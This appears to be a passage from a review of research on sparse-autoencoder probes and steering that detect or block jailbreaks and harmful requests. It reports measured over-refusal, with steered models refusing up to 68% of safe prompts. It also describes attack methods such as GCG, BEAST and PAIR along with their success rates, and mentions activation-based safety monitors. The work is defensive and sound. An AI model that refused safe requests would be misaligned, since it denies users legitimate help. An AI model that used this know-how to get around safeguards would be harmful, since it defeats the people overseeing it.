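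They then created conditions in which an ordinary probe should perform poorly. They cut the training set to as few as two examples, made one class as rare as 5%, or flipped up to half the labels. SAE probes gave no improvement on average in any of these cases. They also changed the test prompts on eight tasks, for example by translating them, and the SAE probes often performed worse than logistic regression.

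Most of the probes read only the last token, so they could miss a harmful phrase in the middle of a long prompt. When the SAE probes instead used each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text, the share of tasks they won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. In a blog post about the paper, its lead authors, Subhash and Josh, report that this share fell to 8.7% once the competing probe could also combine information from all the tokens.

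Averages like these can hide large differences between latents. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, studied how Gemma 2 represents whether a question can be answered, which is relevant to refusals of impossible questions. Residual-stream probes beat SAE latents on questions from the same domain. In other domains, the latents' performance ranged from almost random to better than the probes'. A researcher who tests one latent on one new dataset could therefore conclude that latents generalize better than probes, or that they generalize worse.

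### A probe on refusal latents

Yeo and colleagues report the opposite result, and for refusal itself. They trained classifiers on openly harmful and harmless requests, then tested them on harmful requests of two kinds: direct ones, and disguised ones that the model had answered. One classifier was a linear probe. The other read only the refusal latents they had identified in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. A classifier that tracks refusal should call the direct requests harmful and the successful jailbreaks harmless, and Yeo and colleagues counted those as the right answers:

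| Model | Classifier | Right on direct requests | Right on successful jailbreaks | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma | Linear probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Gemma | Refusal latents | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Llama | Linear probe | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.51 |
| Llama | Refusal latents | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.75 |

Smith and colleagues would have labelled the successful jailbreaks as harmful, the opposite of the label Yeo and colleagues used. The linear probe on Llama classified 97% of them as harmful, which would then count as correct. If the labels in that column are reversed, the linear probe scores higher on both models, by about 0.97 to 0.59 on Llama and 0.67 to 0.52 on Gemma. That wouldn't make it a good detector, because every test prompt was harmful and a classifier that always answered "harmful" would score 1. But it shows that Smith and colleagues measured whether the user wants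 something harmful, while Yeo and colleagues measured whether the model treats the request as something to refuse.

The training prompts also differed. DeepMind trained its probes on prompts that included four jailbreaks and several harmless prompts that looked harmful, whereas Yeo and colleagues used only plain requests. Harm and refusal nearly always occur together in plain requests, so the labels don't determine which of the two a linear probe learns.

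Yeo and colleagues had already selected the refusal latents for their causal effect on refusal, so the latents carried information about which part of the activation controls refusal. Their result shows that this information helps, but not that it has to come from an SAE. A fairer baseline would be the activation's projection onto the refusal direction, or a linear probe trained to separate harmful requests that the model refused from those it answered.

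The two results fit the earlier finding that Llama often detects the harm in a jailbreak but answers anyway. A company that screens requests would want the probe for harm, while a researcher investigating how a jailbreak works would need both.

### Steering one latent in Phi-3

Early attempts to defend a model by steering with SAE latents came at a high price. O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, worked with Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini. They asked it how to make a Molotov cocktail and listed the latents that were active on at least two tokens of its refusal. There were fewer than 100. They tested candidates from this list on 250 other prompts and kept the one that most reliably increased refusals of unsafe requests. They then held it at a fixed strength of 10 or 12, whatever the prompt, and compared this with a system prompt that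 told the model to consider safety before answering:

| Defence | Unsafe prompts refused | Multi-turn attacks that succeeded | Safe prompts refused | General knowledge (MMLU) | School mathematics (GSM8K) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 58.3% | 55.9% | 6.0% | 68.8% | 82.5% |
| System prompt | 69.5% | 29.4% | 18.1% | 68.0% | 83.5% |
| Latent at 10 | 90.7% | 42.7% | 40.6% | 58.6% | 70.0% |
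| Latent at 12 | 96.0% | 32.6% | 68.4% | 36.0% | 35.6% |

Steering made the model refuse far more unsafe prompts, but it also made the model refuse safe ones and answer ordinary questions wrongly. Over-refusal can't explain the wrong answers, because the model never refused a question from the knowledge and mathematics tests. The system prompt worked better than steering against multi-turn attacks and barely reduced accuracy, though it also made the model refuse more safe prompts.

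O'Brien and colleagues did not compare the latent with an ordinary steering vector, so the damage may come from strong steering in general rather than from SAEs. Their method was also crude by later standards because it pushed a single latent to the same strength on every prompt.

### Steering with many latents

*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) presents a more careful method, called CC-Delta. It starts with a harmful request and a jailbreak that contains the same request word for word. It then compares each latent's strength on those words in the two settings:

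Δ_i = average over pairs of (mean strength of latent i on the plain request − mean strength on the same words inside the jailbreak)

A statistical test removes latents that don't shift consistently. Another filter removes those that change in more than 95% of pairs, since they probably reflect the jailbreak's template. CC-Delta ranks the remaining latents by how large and how regular their shift is, keeps the top n, and steers with them:

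x → x + α (Δ_1 d_1 + Δ_2 d_2 + …), summed over the selected latents

For given latents and a given α, the added term is one fixed vector, so it can be computed in advance and the SAE isn't needed while the model is running. This makes the steering step 13 to 29 times faster. It also means that CC-Delta is itself a steering vector, and the SAE is used only to construct it.

The obvious alternative to CC-Delta is contrastive activation addition (CAA), which steers with the whole mean difference in activations between plain and jailbroken prompts. Suppose a jailbreak lowers a harm latent by 3 in most pairs and a formatting latent by 4 in every pair, and the two latents' directions are at right angles. The mean difference then points more along the formatting direction than the harm direction. CC-Delta would drop the formatting latent and steer only with the harm latent.

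The researchers learned the vector from five jailbreak templates and tested it on those and seven others, including six that rewrite the request. Safety is 100 minus the average harmfulness of the replies on a scale from 0 to 100. Since stronger steering brings more safety and more damage, they set a limit on the damage. In this table, steering could cost at most 10 points on any of three measures: MMLU, a test of following instructions, and fluency. The reminder is a prompt that asks the model to behave responsibly, and the filter is OpenAI's moderation service, which blocks prompts it considers harmful:

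| Model | No defence | Reminder | CAA | CC-Delta | Input filter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 2B | 53.9 | 60.1 | 60.4 | 63.3 | 82.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 56.2 | 63.8 | 70.1 | 70.5 | 84.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5 | 77.3 | 67.4 | 74.1 | 82.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 53.3 | 64.1 | 57.3 | 70.4 | 78.9 |

CC-Delta beats CAA on every model, but by only 0.4 points on Gemma 2 9B. On Llama, the reminder works better than both CC-Delta and CAA and does no measurable harm. The input filter has the highest scores, but they are overstated because the utility scores assume that it never blocks a harmless prompt.

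The case for CC-Delta is stronger against PAIR, an attack in which another language model keeps rewriting the prompt in response to the target's answers. Here the limit on damage is 25 points, and the filter checks the model's replies:

| Model | No defence | CAA | CC-Delta | Output filter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 2B | 22.0 | 48.4 | 67.5 | 41.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 19.4 | 22.4 | 34.1 | 43.1 |
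| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.3 | 18.3 | 66.7 | 35.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 17.3 | 27.5 | 62.9 | 41.3 |

These gains over CAA are large, but they come with a loss of up to 25 points on a measure, which is a lot for a model in ordinary use. When the loss is limited to 10 points, CC-Delta's safety scores against PAIR are between 25 and 36, below the output filter's on every model.

Fine-tuning is another alternative. Latent adversarial training, which teaches a model to behave safely while an adversary disturbs its activations, raised Qwen's safety to 79.5 on the main set of jailbreaks and lowered its average utility by 1.7 points. CC-Delta at the 10-point limit reached only 70.4 on Qwen and lowered utility by 5.3 points. On Llama, however, latent adversarial training cut utility from 84.2 to 35.9. It also used about twice as much data, and its strength can't be adjusted after training.

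Some evidence suggests that the SAE itself contributes. On Llama, removing either the word-by-word comparison or the statistical filter made the trade-off worse. Adding the word-by-word comparison to CAA made CAA ineffective, so the comparison doesn't work on raw activations. Applying the same filters to another set of directions, such as principal components, would help test whether learned latents are necessary or any way of splitting up the difference would work.

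The method doesn't depend on understanding the latents. Of the top three for Llama, the first fires on text about free speech, the second has no clear pattern, and the third fires on stories about musicians, many of which mention danger or harm. All of the top 25 weaken inside the jailbreak, and only six fire there at all. Good defence often took tens or hundreds of latents, which may help explain why steering with a single latent worked so badly in Phi-3. Across 13 SAEs tested at one layer, neither L0 nor unexplained variance reliably predicted how well steering would work.

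### Inserting an SAE without steering

An SAE can also disrupt some attacks without steering. Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, replaced the activations at one layer with the SAE's reconstructions in six Gemma, Llama and Mistral models with 2 to 70 billion parameters, then attacked the resulting models. GCG, which uses a model's gradients to find a string of tokens that makes it comply, had a median success rate of 55% on the original models and 19% on those with an SAE, even though the attacker could compute gradients through the SAE. For BEAST, which searches without gradients, the rate fell from 19% to 10%.

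Saiyed and colleagues think the SAE acts as a bottleneck that leaves the attack fewer directions to exploit. They found that sparser SAEs gave more protection. Of the strings optimised against the original Gemma 2 9B, 0.9% worked on the version with an SAE at an L0 of 11, and 21.2% worked at an L0 of 310.

Damage to the model could produce the same pattern, because a sparser SAE also discards more of the activation, and a model that writes nonsense rarely gives a harmful answer. The study reports no test of general ability to rule this out. Adding random noise of the same size as the reconstruction error would be a useful control. The SAE also didn't always make the models safer. With harmful requests and no attack, the success rate on Llama 3.1 8B rose from 19% to 26%.

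The results for ready-made jailbreak prompts depend on the judge. The HarmBench classifier found harmful replies to 23% of prompts without the SAE and 16% with it. Another classifier, WildGuard, found 45% and 41%, a difference within the margin of error. A search for refusal phrases found no real difference. Saiyed and colleagues also ran GCG for three times as many steps and report that the defence held, but they optimised those strings against the original model, which is an easier test than a longer attack on the defended model would be.

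### Classifying and writing safety data

*Qwen-Scope* uses latents for two practical tasks. The first is a toxicity classifier that needs no training beyond the SAE. The Qwen Team took 4,000 toxic and clean texts in each of 13 languages and selected latents that fired on many more of the toxic texts than the clean ones. The classifier labels a new text toxic if any of the selected latents fires anywhere in it.

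In English, this simple rule had an F1 above 0.90 on 1,000 other texts for both Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B. With a tenth of the labelled data, it kept about 99% of its performance across languages. Latents selected in English also worked well in Russian and French, but less well in Arabic and Chinese, and worst in Amharic. The rule lets a user see which latent and which word triggered a decision. However, the Qwen Team did not compare it with a linear probe trained on the same texts, so the result doesn't show that the SAE improves accuracy. Toxic language also differs from harmful intent, since a polite request can be dangerous.

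The second task is to write training data for refusal. The team looked for latents whose descriptions were relevant to safety but which never fired on an existing set of safety examples. A language model then wrote prompts to match each description, and the team kept the prompts that activated the intended latent. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on general instructions plus various safety data:

| Safety data | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless prompts refused | Safety accuracy |
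| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 73.0% | 3.5% | 61.75% |
| 8,000 real examples | 22.0% | 34.5% | 71.75% |
| 4,000 real, 4,000 synthetic without target latents | 20.0% | 36.0% | 72.00% |
| 4,000 real, 4,000 written for missing latents | 24.0% | 20.5% | 77.75% |
| 120,000 real examples | 21.0% | 21.5% | 78.75% |

With 8,000 examples, the method nearly matched the accuracy reached with 120,000 real ones. Its improvement over the other 8,000-example sets came entirely from fewer refusals of harmless prompts, while slightly more attacks succeeded. That is still valuable because over-refusal is a common side effect of safety training. A useful further comparison would find and fill the gaps in the data without an SAE, for example by grouping prompts by topic and writing more for the rare groups.

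### Discovery and detection

A common reply to the negative results is that the experiments test SAEs on the wrong task. A probe is hard to beat when there are clean labels for a known concept, but the main attraction of SAEs is that they may reveal unknown concepts.

Marks, an interpretability researcher, raised a related objection to the DeepMind study. Marks argued that even if an SAE split activations perfectly into concepts that people understand, a probe on a few latents might not generalise better than a linear probe. On this view, the study tested whether classifiers generalise better when they rely on few concepts, which isn't really a question about SAEs. Marks would find it fairer to let people read what the latents mean and choose which ones the probe may use.

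One of the DeepMind researchers replied that people care about recognising harmful intent, and that such a large gap suggests the SAE has not found the right concept. Another reader suggested that the model's concept of harm may differ slightly from the labellers'. An SAE that captured the model's concept exactly would then perform worse than a probe trained on the labels. Predicting whether the model will refuse would avoid this problem, because the labels would come from the model's behaviour.

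Discoveries made with SAEs should also be compared with baselines. The question-mark latent is an example of an SAE revealing something its users had not looked for. Kantamneni and colleagues found similar cases, including a latent that exposed wrongly labelled sentences in a grammar dataset. But they could then find the same faults with an ordinary probe, by looking at the text it scored highest. Subhash and Josh still found the SAE much more convenient, because Neuronpedia already had pages for its latents. They also expect an ordinary probe to miss a fault that is only the second or third strongest signal in the data.

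Marks sees more value in using SAEs when a concept is known but no data isolates it. If every nurse in a training set is a woman and every professor a man, a classifier of professions may learn gender instead, and the labels can't correct it. Someone with an SAE can switch off the latents for gender. The refusal-latent probe solved a similar problem, since harm and refusal coincide in plain requests. Another participant doubted that the problem would often arise in practice, because people can usually collect examples that separate the two concepts. For refusal, they can use jailbreaks that work and harmless requests that the model refuses.

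For refusal research, this suggests using an SAE to find possible causes and simpler methods to test them. After using a latent to identify a possible trigger, such as domination in the hugging experiment, a researcher can collect prompts about it, train a probe or compute a steering vector, and check whether the idea holds without the SAE.

The large laboratories still work on interpretability, but with more modest aims. Google DeepMind still released Gemma Scope 2 later in 2025, and lists jailbreaks among the behaviours it could help researchers study. Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* describes the Anthropic team's move from trying to explain networks completely to work that could improve safety within 18 months. The team has had more success with tools that express a model's activations in words. Anthropic already uses monitors built on these tools, but the team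 does not yet consider the monitors reliable enough to be the main defence.
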